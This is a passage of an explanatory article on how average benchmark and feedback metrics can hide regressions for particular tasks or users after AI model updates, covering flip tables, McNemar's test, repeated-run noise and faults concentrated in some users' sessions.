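# How aggregate metrics hide individual-level regressions after model updates

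## What an update changes and how vendors check it

Companies that run AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude keep changing them after release, often under the same name. A model update is any change that alters what users of a named product get, whether it is made to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), its instructions, its settings or the system that serves it. To decide whether an update is an improvement, vendors rely heavily on aggregate metrics, which average results over many tasks, requests or users. Examples include the share of programming problems a model solves and the share of answers that earn a thumbs-up. A regression is behaviour that worsened after an update. Because an average can rise while some of the results behind it fall, an update can cause regressions for particular tasks or people even when every aggregate metric the vendor follows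 holds steady or improves.

Suppose a bookkeeper has used the same AI assistant for a year to sort invoices. One day it starts ignoring the column order she asks for, and she finds thirty people on a forum with similar stories. The vendor investigates and replies that the new version scores two points higher than the old one on its tests and that user ratings are flat. She takes this as a denial of what she saw, while the vendor's engineers consider her post an anecdote. But her report and the vendor's reply don't conflict, because the average can rise even if the assistant gets worse at sorting her invoices. Real disputes of this kind can turn bitter. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, felt "gaslit" by the company's replies to their complaints.

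### The layers of a deployed product

Users talk to a stack of software with a model at the bottom, and a vendor can change any part of the stack. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what vendors disclose about changes after release, sorts these changes into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer.

At the model layer, the vendor changes the weights, usually by training the model further. It can also quantize them, storing each number with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run. The vendor can keep the same product name throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, offered ten successive releases over nineteen months under the name "deepseek-chat" in its API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model).

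The system layer includes much of what people often overlook: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), safety filters, search, access to tools, and the amount of computation the vendor allows for each answer. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company changed the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, while the model remained GPT-5.2 Instant. This layer also includes the handling of memory and the default reasoning effort, which governs how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic changed both in Claude Code in the spring of 2026, but the API stayed the same, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

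The harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools, also handles its memory. A model can take in only so much text at once. When a long session in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approaches that limit, the harness has the model summarise the conversation, clears everything and starts again from the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account of the Codex team's investigation into user complaints, reports that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. Someone who works in one long session can therefore get worse answers than someone who starts a new session each morning, even though both use the same model weights.

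Vendors can also redirect requests to a different model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) records that from 8 October 2026 Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to its successor, gemini-3.8-flash. Hardware can matter even when the request reaches the right model, because vendors run the same weights on several kinds of chip and a compiler translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for each kind. The Codex team tested each type of hardware in its fleet, found slight performance problems on some older machines and removed those machines. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic traced a run of bad answers in 2025 to faults in its infrastructure, routing and compilation.

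The surface layer is the difference between the products through which people use a model. A chatbot and an API may share a model name but run different versions or system prompts. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven vendors that operate both, and none disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running. This makes it hard for outsiders to check a complaint, because tests run through the API may not reflect what the user saw in the app.

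The statement "the model has not changed" is therefore narrower than it sounds. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that the model is stored in a static file, that every server loads the same file and runs the same software, and that the company had not changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. This covers the weights and serving software fairly completely. But the quoted passage does not mention the system prompt, and users have no reason to care which layer a change came from.

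Facchini calls it "version drift" when the model stays the same but the vendor changes how it is served, and "product drift" when the name comes to refer to a different model. Facchini also tested whether a model under a frozen, dated name keeps behaving the same way. The test prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a venture investor and decide how much money to give startups whose founders differed only in name and university. It ran in September 2025 and again a year later, with byte-identical prompts and 5,400 calls each time. The pattern of preferences across nine contrasts between kinds of founder differed between the two runs (joint p = 0.005). The bonus for founders from elite universities shrank to about four fifths of its earlier size, and a repeat five weeks later gave nearly the same figure as the second run.

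Any auditor would be cautious about relying heavily on this evidence, because no single contrast survived the strictest correction for multiple testing and there is no record of which version the server reported during the 2025 run.

The evidence is limited. No single contrast remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple testing, and the 2025 run did not record which version the server reported. Outputs alone also cannot show whether OpenAI changed the serving system or replaced the model.

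### The usual checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the steps the company takes before updating ChatGPT, and the list is a reasonable guide to the types of evaluation in use.

Vendors' checks begin with benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of test problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. The usual score is a mean over tasks, and a simple mean counts each task equally, regardless of how often users send similar requests. The tests also run only under the configuration the testers chose, so a suite of short, fresh conversations cannot reveal a fault that appears only in long ones.

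In expert spot checks, which OpenAI staff call "vibe checks", experienced employees talk to the new model and judge it without averaging results. They can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, but there are few of them and they bring their own habits and tasks. A vendor can also easily overrule their impressions by citing a metric, as OpenAI did before launching an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which it withdrew within days. Safety evaluations can also block a launch, but at the time OpenAI aimed them mostly at harm by malicious users, which has little to do with regressions in ordinary work such as bookkeeping.

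In an A/B test, the vendor gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their average outcomes with those of other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and usage patterns. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates include only rated answers, so they leave out users who never rate. If every rating counts equally, someone who rates fifty answers has fifty times as much influence on the rates as someone who rates one.

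Finally, a vendor can release an update to a small share of its traffic, watch for problems and then widen the release. The averages at this stage cover whatever traffic happens to arrive. If a product has a million users and a fault affects one in a thousand of them, a release to one per cent of users reaches ten thousand people, about ten of whom are affected.

The Codex investigation shows that these checks can miss problems that users report. Complaints rose around the launch of a new model in September 2025, but the team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use of the product or in its top-line metrics. Tibo says the engineers then rebuilt the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had served it, and moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as outside customers.

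### Task, request, user, subgroup

"No regression" is an incomplete claim until someone says what the vendor counted. Write *s*<sub>old</sub>(*i*) and *s*<sub>new</sub>(*i*) for the scores of the old and new versions on item *i*, with *n* items in all. A vendor's claim is usually about the mean change:

(1/*n*) Σ [*s*<sub>new</sub>(*i*) − *s*<sub>old</sub>(*i*)] ≥ 0

A user who hears "nothing got worse" may take it to mean that *s*<sub>new</sub>(*i*) ≥ *s*<sub>old</sub>(*i*) for every item *i*. This is much stronger than the claim that the aggregate score did not fall. It implies the weaker claim, but the aggregate can rise even when some items get worse. The meaning of both claims depends on what counts as an item.

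If the items are tasks, the claim is about a list of problems that someone selected, and both versions can attempt every one. If they are requests, the claim is about traffic, and people who send more requests count for more. If they are users, each person counts once. A claim about subgroups, meaning sets of users who share a trait such as language or years of experience with the product, is a separate claim for each group. Engineers also divide traffic into slices by how requests are made or served, for instance resumed sessions, and one user can move in and out of a slice several times a day.

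An invented product with 1,000 users shows how far the answers can diverge.

| | Users | Requests per user per day | Good answers before | Good answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 50 | 80% | 84% |
| Light users | 900 | 2 | 80% | 76% |

The share of good answers across all requests rises from 80 to 81.9 per cent after the update, because heavy users send 5,000 of the 6,800 daily requests. If each user is weighted equally, the average falls from 80 to 76.8 per cent, because nine in ten are light users, whose share of good answers drops by an average of four points. Losses among light users could be very uneven, since the average would be the same if 100 of them lost 36 points each and the other 800 lost nothing.

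Vendors' public statements do not always include how many people a fault affected. In its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said that one fault affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but those requests could have come from few people or many.

### What a cluster of complaints can mean

A complaint cluster is a group of similar complaints close together in time, product or type of use. It may reflect a general decline, in which the new version does worse at most things for most people. Aggregate metrics are good at catching this. A general decline is unlikely if a broad set of tests, run on the product as customers receive it, shows no drop.

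The same result is weak evidence against a decline confined to some users or tasks. In that case, the complaints and the average may both be accurate. The bookkeeper could easily have experienced such a decline.

It could also be a change of behaviour without loss of ability. The assistant can still sort the columns, but it now needs a more explicit instruction, or it writes a shorter answer and leaves the table out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for assessing deployed language-model systems, offers a simple measure of such changes:

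*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>t+1</sub>(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. *D* is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome. A value above zero doesn't prove failure, since the new outcome may be better, and *D* misses changes in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same. *D* therefore has to be used with a correctness score. Lost ability and changed behaviour have different remedies, though the distinction may be little comfort to someone whose routine has broken. A new prompt may fix changed behaviour but won't necessarily restore a lost ability.

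The remaining possibility is that nothing changed. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same version can answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. At those rates, a user who repeats fifty old questions should expect between one and four different answers without any update.

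A single cluster of complaints can have several of these causes. The Codex team found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. It also found that customers were connecting more outside tools to Codex than before, which made their setups more complex. It found no single large fault behind the complaints. Some of the people complaining had encountered a real fault, and others may have changed their own setups without thinking of it as a change.

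## How a higher average can contain many new errors

Readers can't tell from the change in an overall score how many tasks an update fixed and how many it broke, because fixes and breakages partly cancel out. Counting them requires running the old and new versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task.

### The flip table

Suppose a vendor tests the old and new versions of a model on 10,000 tasks and marks every answer right or wrong. The old version gets 80 per cent right and the new version 82 per cent.

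| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 7,700 | 300 | 8,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,200 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

The 300 tasks that only the old version got right are negative flips, and the 500 that only the new version got right are positive flips. Write *N* and *P* for these two counts, *B* for the number of tasks that both versions got right, and *n* for the total. The old accuracy is (*B* + *N*)/*n* and the new accuracy is (*B* + *P*)/*n*, so *B* disappears when we subtract one from the other:

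new accuracy − old accuracy = (*P* − *N*)/*n* = (500 − 300)/10,000 = 2 percentage points

The change in the score depends only on the difference between the number of tasks fixed (positive flips) and the number broken (negative flips). A new version that fixed 200 tasks and broke none would also gain two points. So would one that fixed all 2,000 of the old version's failures but broke 1,800 other tasks. Scores of 80 and 82 per cent are therefore compatible with any number of broken tasks from 0 to 1,800. If the two versions made their errors independently, we would expect 0.80 × 0.18 × 10,000 = 1,440 negative flips. The 300 in the example is much lower, which is plausible for two versions of one product that mostly fail on the same tasks.

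Researchers define the negative flip rate as a share of either all tasks or only the tasks that the old version got right. Here, the 300 newly failed tasks are 3 per cent of all 10,000 tasks and 3.75 per cent of the 8,000 that the old version got right. The two rates can differ much more when the old version was weak. If it got only 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks right and the new version gets 500 of those wrong, the rate is 5 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second. The second is more relevant to people who built a routine around tasks the old version got right.

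Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a compatibility score, which measures backward compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps:

*C* = *B*/(*B* + *N*) = 7,700/8,000 = 96.25 per cent

This is one minus the second negative flip rate. They took the idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the system with a version that is 98 per cent accurate instead of 95, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting its predictions about them.

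To check whether the two-point gain could be luck, a vendor can use McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the flips. If neither version is better on average, each flip is equally likely to be positive or negative, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(*P* − *N*)²/(*P* + *N*) = 200²/800 = 50

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time, so chance is a very poor explanation here. When there are few flips, statisticians use an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities.

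However, McNemar's test can't show that an update broke nothing. The statistic would be zero for an update that fixed 1,000 of 10,000 tasks and broke another 1,000. "No significant change" on this test means only that the vendor didn't detect a difference between the number of fixes and the number of breakages.

### What 3 per cent means for one person

A negative flip rate of 3 per cent sounds small, but most people use an assistant for more than one thing. Take a user with 20 routine tasks, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of becoming a negative flip. The chance of losing at least one is

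1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

so nearly half of such users lose something in an update that raised the average. If all 20 tasks worked before the update, the right figure to use is 3.75 per cent, and the chance rises to about 53 per cent.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that tasks break independently. The bookkeeper's tasks all involve invoices and tables, so whatever breaks one may well break the others. In the extreme case, 3 per cent of users lose all 20 tasks and everyone else loses none. The average loss is still 0.6 tasks per user, the same as if tasks broke independently. Correlation means that fewer users lose any tasks, but the affected users lose more and have more reason to complain.

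### Early measurements

Researchers first counted flips on classifiers, models that choose a label from a fixed list. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000. In one case, the classifiers predicted which patients would die in hospital. The successor ranked patients by risk more accurately, scoring 0.77 compared with the old classifier's 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it got 60 per cent of the old classifier's right answers wrong, which gave it a compatibility score of 0.40.

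The result shows that one aggregate metric, the ranking score, can improve while many individual decisions get worse. It doesn't show that accuracy improved too, because a ranking score doesn't measure accuracy. If the old classifier was right about more than 62.5 per cent of patients, losing 60 per cent of those correct answers must have lowered overall accuracy, even if the new classifier got every other patient right.

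Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how many flips occur when a model is retrained without any improvement. They trained a simple classifier twice on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Over 25 trials, both classifiers averaged 70.5 per cent accuracy, but the second kept only 94.5 per cent of the first one's right answers. On their test set of 1,973 cases, that is about 77 negative flips with no gain in accuracy.

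Larger models behave similarly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers of the same design that started from different random weights. Both labelled 78.3 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the photographs. If the differences split evenly, 5.2 per cent of all photographs were negative flips, meaning the first model labelled them correctly and the second did not. Replacing AlexNet, an early design, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on 3 per cent of photographs.

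Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, did the same for BERT, a language model that companies widely used to classify text. One task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points on about 40,000 pairs, but 2.82 per cent of all pairs became negative flips. The larger model got roughly 1,130 pairs wrong that the smaller one had got right, while correcting the smaller model's errors on roughly 1,270 others.

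Retraining the old, smaller BERT with a different seed produced 2.32 per cent negative flips on the same task, so retraining alone could account for most of the larger model's negative flips. On a test of grammatical judgement, a new seed caused slightly more negative flips (3.36 per cent) than the larger model did (3.16 per cent). *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) extended the finding to tasks whose output is a structure instead of a single label, where a new seed caused at least 1.55 per cent negative flips.

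These flips have a random origin, but a classifier of this kind normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a user whose case flipped will keep getting the wrong answer until the next update. When a vendor retrains a model on better data, these flips occur in addition to any effects of the new data.

The harm from new errors depends on which inputs they affect. Srivastava and colleagues simulated a company that detects fake receipts using character recognition and a list of misspelled brand names such as "Nlke". They retrained the recogniser on five times as much data, but included mislabelled examples of look-alike characters. Its overall accuracy rose from 64 to 77 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 89 to 10 per cent on the digit 0 and from 77 to 17 per cent on the lower-case l. They estimated that the chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55 to 86 per cent. Accuracy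 on the capital Z also fell sharply, although they had not mislabelled it, so checking only the characters with bad labels would have missed part of the damage.

The main reason for caution about all such counts is that a test set may contain examples that hardly anyone meets in practice, and flips on those examples do users little harm.

### Flips in language models

Recent measurements on language models show much larger losses on some tests. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, mainly tried to predict flips, but they also published the counts. They compared successive versions of small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, always taking the most probable next word to get one reproducible answer per task. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and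 MATH has harder ones.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

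The change in a model's accuracy poorly predicts how many of its earlier correct answers it loses. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma's accuracy rose 14 points and Llama's fell slightly, yet both lost roughly a quarter or more of their earlier correct answers. Qwen's accuracy gains on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K were similar, but its loss rates differed by a factor of eleven.

Part of the MMLU-Pro loss is probably due to chance. The models had to choose an option without working through the problem, and the old Qwen was right on only about two in five questions. Some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect a new version to repeat them. On GSM8K, the old model was right on most problems, and the new one got few of those wrong.

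### A replaced search component

Many AI products search a collection of documents before they answer, and a vendor can replace the search component without changing the language model. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) studied how this replacement affects individual searches. The old component was BM25, an established formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The replacements were three neural search models, BGE, E5 and SPLADE.

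They used three public collections with 3,452, 7,405 and 648 questions. The first two draw on Wikipedia and the third on financial discussions. A search succeeded if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top *k* results, for *k* of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Three models, three collections and five values of *k* give 45 comparisons.

In all 45 comparisons, the replacement succeeded on more questions than BM25 but failed on some that BM25 had handled. On the first collection, when the top ten results counted, E5 raised the number of successes from 1,600 to 2,959. It gained 1,422 questions and lost 63, or 3.9 per cent of BM25's successes. When only the top result counted, BGE raised successes from 517 to 1,225 but lost 194 of BM25's successes, or 37.5 per cent. Across all models and collections, the share of BM25's successes lost ranged from 8.6 to 37.5 per cent for the top result and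 from 1.9 to 12.4 per cent for the top ten.

Ranking passages doesn't involve the random word choice that makes a chatbot's answers vary, so these flips come from differences between the components, not run-to-run noise. Any change causes some flips. When Irankhah and Arif adjusted one BM25 setting at a time, the two variants turned 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes on the first collection into failures. The neural replacements did this to 63 to 97.

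On the first collection, when the search returned ten results, BGE lost 60 earlier successes that E5 kept, while E5 lost 26 that BGE kept. Chance would rarely produce this difference (exact McNemar's test, *p* = 0.0003). On the financial questions, E5 lost more than BGE when the search returned 20 or 50 results. A vendor therefore can't choose one replacement as the safest for every customer.

The size of the loss also depends on what counts as success. The second collection contains questions that require several facts, so one relevant passage often isn't enough to answer them. With ten results, the three replacements lost 1.9 to 2.4 per cent of BM25's successes under the lenient rule, which requires only one relevant passage. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to appear, the replacements lost 12.3 to 17.3 per cent.

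A lost search doesn't always make the final answer wrong. When a small language model answered the flipped questions using the old and new search results, only 15 to 21 per cent of the lost searches turned a right answer into a wrong one, mainly because the model had usually answered wrongly even with BM25's passages. Where it had answered correctly, the replacement's passages led to a wrong answer in 76 of 79 cases. This result comes from one small model on one collection, but it suggests that broken searches most harm people who were getting good answers.

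### Why one run per task is not enough

Language models' answers vary randomly between runs, so a flip table can include negative flips that the update did not cause. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of solving a task before and after an update. If a tester runs each version once, the chance that the old version succeeds and the new one fails is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 25 per cent for a task that the model solves half the time and 9 per cent for one that it solves nine times in ten.

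Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software through a harness. They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, with nothing changed between runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings, so the two-point gain in the example could easily be due to chance.

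Results on individual tasks varied more. In five attempts at each task, an agent built on the model Devstral-2 solved 76.2 per cent of tasks at least once but only 49.1 per cent every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 27.1 per cent of tasks.

We can use this to estimate how many negative flips a tester should expect when the agent hasn't changed. Let *q* = *p*(1 − *p*) be the chance of a negative flip between two runs of the same agent. The chance of mixed results in five runs is 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵, which simplifies to 5*q*(1 − *q*). Since *q* is at most a quarter, *q* is between 1/5 and 4/15 of the chance of mixed results. Mixed results on 27.1 per cent of tasks therefore imply a negative flip rate of 5.4 to 7.2 per cent, or 27 to 36 of the 500 tasks.

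Testers sometimes try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. Bjarnason and colleagues still found similar variation at that setting, because small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can change an early word and lead the agent to take different steps. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) had earlier found accuracy differences of up to 15 per cent across ten runs of models that should have been deterministic, in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. Even a perfectly reproducible run would yield only one answer per task, while users of a product with a higher temperature get a range of answers.

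Single runs can also miss real losses. If a task's success rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the chance of seeing a negative flip is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. More than half the time, the two runs have the same outcome and the tester records no change.

The remedy is to run each version several times on the same tasks and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when testers compare two models task by task, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks. Averaging reduces the noise from the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference testers can detect is about 11 points when they compare overall scores from single runs, and between 2 and 4 points when they compare task by task and average over repeated runs.

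### The Reliable Change Index

Wang's figures concern the average. To find out which individual questions changed, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology. Therapists use the Reliable Change Index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in 1991, to judge whether one patient's improvement is larger than measurement error. Cacioli put benchmark questions in the place of patients:

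RCI(*i*) = [*p*<sub>new</sub>(*i*) − *p*<sub>old</sub>(*i*)]/*S*<sub>diff</sub>

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of right answers when a version attempts question *i* ten times. The error term *S*<sub>diff</sub> combines the measurement errors of the two versions:

*S*<sub>diff</sub> = √(SEM<sub>old</sub>² + SEM<sub>new</sub>²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

SD is the standard deviation of the shares across questions. The reliability *r* measures how well the results of five of the runs agree with those of the other five. An index above 1.96 means the model has reliably improved on that question, and an index below −1.96 means it has reliably got worse.

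Cacioli asked four small models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, with 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 38.6 per cent between Llama 3 and 3.1, and from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Llama 3.1 did reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0 per cent of questions and worse on 10.3 per cent. Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5 on 15.3 per cent and worse on 12.7 per cent. Declines outnumbered improvements in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen, while each pair improved on balance in its other three subjects.

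This would be good evidence that a small gain in the average can hide large changes in both directions, but the paper has several problems that limit how much of it is usable.

The Llama counts are inconsistent. On the whole benchmark of 2,000 questions, 11.0 per cent (220) improved and 10.3 per cent (206) deteriorated. Cacioli also reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations on a subset of 952 questions, which leaves out those with no detectable change because both versions were always right or always wrong. But a subset can't contain more changed questions than the whole. The smaller counts add up to 426, which matches other totals in the paper, but they don't fit the published cut-off, a change of 0.167. Any question that moved by two answers in ten should count under that cut-off, and Cacioli reports that 56.4 per cent of the 952 questions, about 537, moved at least that far. The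 Qwen counts for the subset and the whole benchmark do agree.

The error term is also too small for most questions that can change. Cacioli uses one value for all questions, 0.085 in the Llama pair. More than half of the questions were always answered correctly or always incorrectly, so they had no visible noise and pulled the value down. For a question with a 60 per cent chance of a right answer, the binomial standard error of the difference between two sets of ten runs is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.22. A move from 7/10 to 5/10 is smaller than that, but it gives an index of −2.35 and counts as reliable deterioration. If a question has an even chance of a right answer and nothing changes, its score will still differ by at least two out of ten between sets about half the time.

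Cacioli acknowledges that a single error term is a simplification, but reports that separate terms for easy, medium and hard questions flagged even more changes. Cacioli therefore concludes that the main analysis is conservative. This is hard to reconcile with the binomial error, which exceeds 0.085 for any question with a success rate between about 4 and 96 per cent.

A permutation test intended to check whether more questions changed than noise would produce can't do so. It shuffles the labels "old" and "new" a thousand times and counts improvements and deteriorations each time. Swapping the labels on a question's two sets of answers only reverses the direction of its change, so a question that improved by three in ten instead deteriorates by three in ten. The total number of changed questions therefore stays the same in every shuffle.

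The test can detect an imbalance between improvements and deteriorations, much as McNemar's test does. The published thresholds for chance, 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen, are what coin tosses would give for 426 and 560 changed questions. Cacioli compares the Llama threshold with 321 and 270 and finds both significant. The matching counts are 220 and 206, both below 229.

### What survives

Even without the index, the data contain good evidence that accuracy fell on some questions. In the Llama pair, the 952 questions moved up or down by 0.31 on average, for a total of about 295 questions' worth of right answers. The net gain was 1.6 per cent of 2,000 questions, or 32. For the upward movements to exceed the downward ones by 32, the downward ones must come to about 131.

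Sampling noise explains part of that. If no question had really got worse, we would expect at most about 84 from noise, even if all 952 questions had an even chance of a right answer, which is when noise is greatest. The rest is real deterioration. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 190, compared with at most 57 from noise, even though Cacioli's permutation test found nothing unusual about Qwen's deteriorations.

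Noise would not explain most of the large changes on individual questions either. For half of the 426 Llama questions in the smaller count, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least five. If the odds of a correct answer were even both before and after the update, a change that large would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. Noise would therefore account for around 40 of the 952 questions, but at least 213 changed that much.

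The results by subject are weaker. There were 0.66 improvements for every deterioration in Llama's physics questions and 0.80 in Qwen's law questions. If each subject held about a quarter of the changed questions, the physics imbalance would be fairly unlikely to be chance (*p* of about 0.03, before adjusting for the comparison of four subjects), but the law imbalance could easily be chance (*p* of about 0.2). Cacioli's own significance test compares improved, unchanged and deteriorated questions across subjects, so it can give a positive result merely because some subjects had more changes than others.

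Cacioli also compared the index with single runs at temperature zero for the Llama pair. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classed 83 of them (25 per cent) as unchanged. The paper describes this as falsely flagging 25 per cent of unchanged questions, but there were 1,572 unchanged questions, so the correct figure is about 5 per cent. The single runs also showed no change on 179 (42 per cent) of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. Some of these are real changes that a single run missed, and others are probably noise that the index misclassified as change.

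All four models were small and the questions were multiple choice, so the rates are weak evidence about the products most people use. Cacioli recommends at least three samples per question, which can help with an average over many questions, but checking a single complaint can take many more. If the success rate on one task fell from 70 to 50 per cent, a tester would need about 46 runs of each version before a drop of that size exceeded 1.96 standard errors.

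## Faults that hit some users repeatedly and barely move the average

Those 46 runs can settle a complaint only if the tester repeats the task under the conditions in which it fails. Many faults in deployed products appear only on certain servers or in sessions that have been left open for a long time. Runs made under other conditions miss these faults, and a vendor's average over all conditions barely changes because the good results far outnumber the bad ones.

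### Dilution

Suppose an update breaks something in one slice of a product's traffic. The slice makes up 2 per cent of requests, and its success rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent. All other requests still succeed 80 per cent of the time. The overall rate is then

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 50% = 79.4%

To work out how many runs a vendor needs to notice this, we can use the standard approximation for comparing two success rates, which Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, builds into a software library for comparing language models:

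*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>old</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>old</sub>) + *p*<sub>new</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>)]/(*p*<sub>old</sub> − *p*<sub>new</sub>)²

Here *n* is the number of runs per version. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop. Distinguishing 79.4 from 80 per cent takes about 70,000 runs of each version. A vendor that tests only the affected slice needs 36 runs of each version, because it has to distinguish 50 from 80 per cent.

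The gap is so large because the formula divides by the square of the drop. About 1,400 of the 70,000 runs fall in the broken slice, and the rest contribute only noise. The same 30-point fault gets easier or harder to see depending on how much traffic it touches:

| Share of traffic affected | Overall success rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 36 |
| 16% | 75.2% | about 1,200 |
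| 2% | 79.4% | about 70,000 |
| 0.8% | 79.76% | about 440,000 |

Running both versions on the same tasks helps, but a vendor would still need more than 20,000 tasks to detect a drop of 0.6 points, assuming the rate of random flips estimated earlier for an unchanged coding agent. The vendor could use fewer tasks by running each one several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this trade-off.

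A large vendor handles 70,000 requests quickly, but a drop of 0.6 points in the success rate of its live traffic has many possible causes. Suppose a fifth of requests are hard and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 85 per cent of the time, for an average of 80 per cent. If hard requests rise to 22.4 per cent of the total, the average falls by 0.6 points even though nothing is broken.

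Running a fixed test suite more times may not help find these faults. If every test starts a fresh session, the suite will never trigger a fault that occurs only in resumed sessions.

### Concentration

An average over requests also leaves out who gets the failures. Take 10,000 users who send 50 requests each, and let 1 per cent of all requests fail. Fifty is a modest number for a programming tool, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. If failures strike at random, the chance that a user sees at least one is

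1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 40 per cent. If the same 1 per cent of users get all the failures, 99 per cent of users see none.

| | Failures strike at random | Failures always strike the same users |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Users with at least one failure | about 3,950 | 100 |
| Average failures per affected user | 1.3 | 50 |
| Users with five or more failures | 1 or 2 | 100 |

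The vendor's failure rate is 1 per cent in both cases. If the vendor instead counts users who met the fault at least once, the concentrated fault looks forty times smaller than the random one, although the product has stopped working for a hundred people. With random failures, most affected users would just try again. The hundred would complain, and their colleagues could truthfully reply that the product works for them.

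Real faults usually fall between these extremes. They depend on the user's situation, such as which server handles the conversation or how long the user leaves it idle, so they recur for some people without affecting every request.

### Claude in August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a fault that was diluted in the average but concentrated among some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this fault and two others that overlapped with it.

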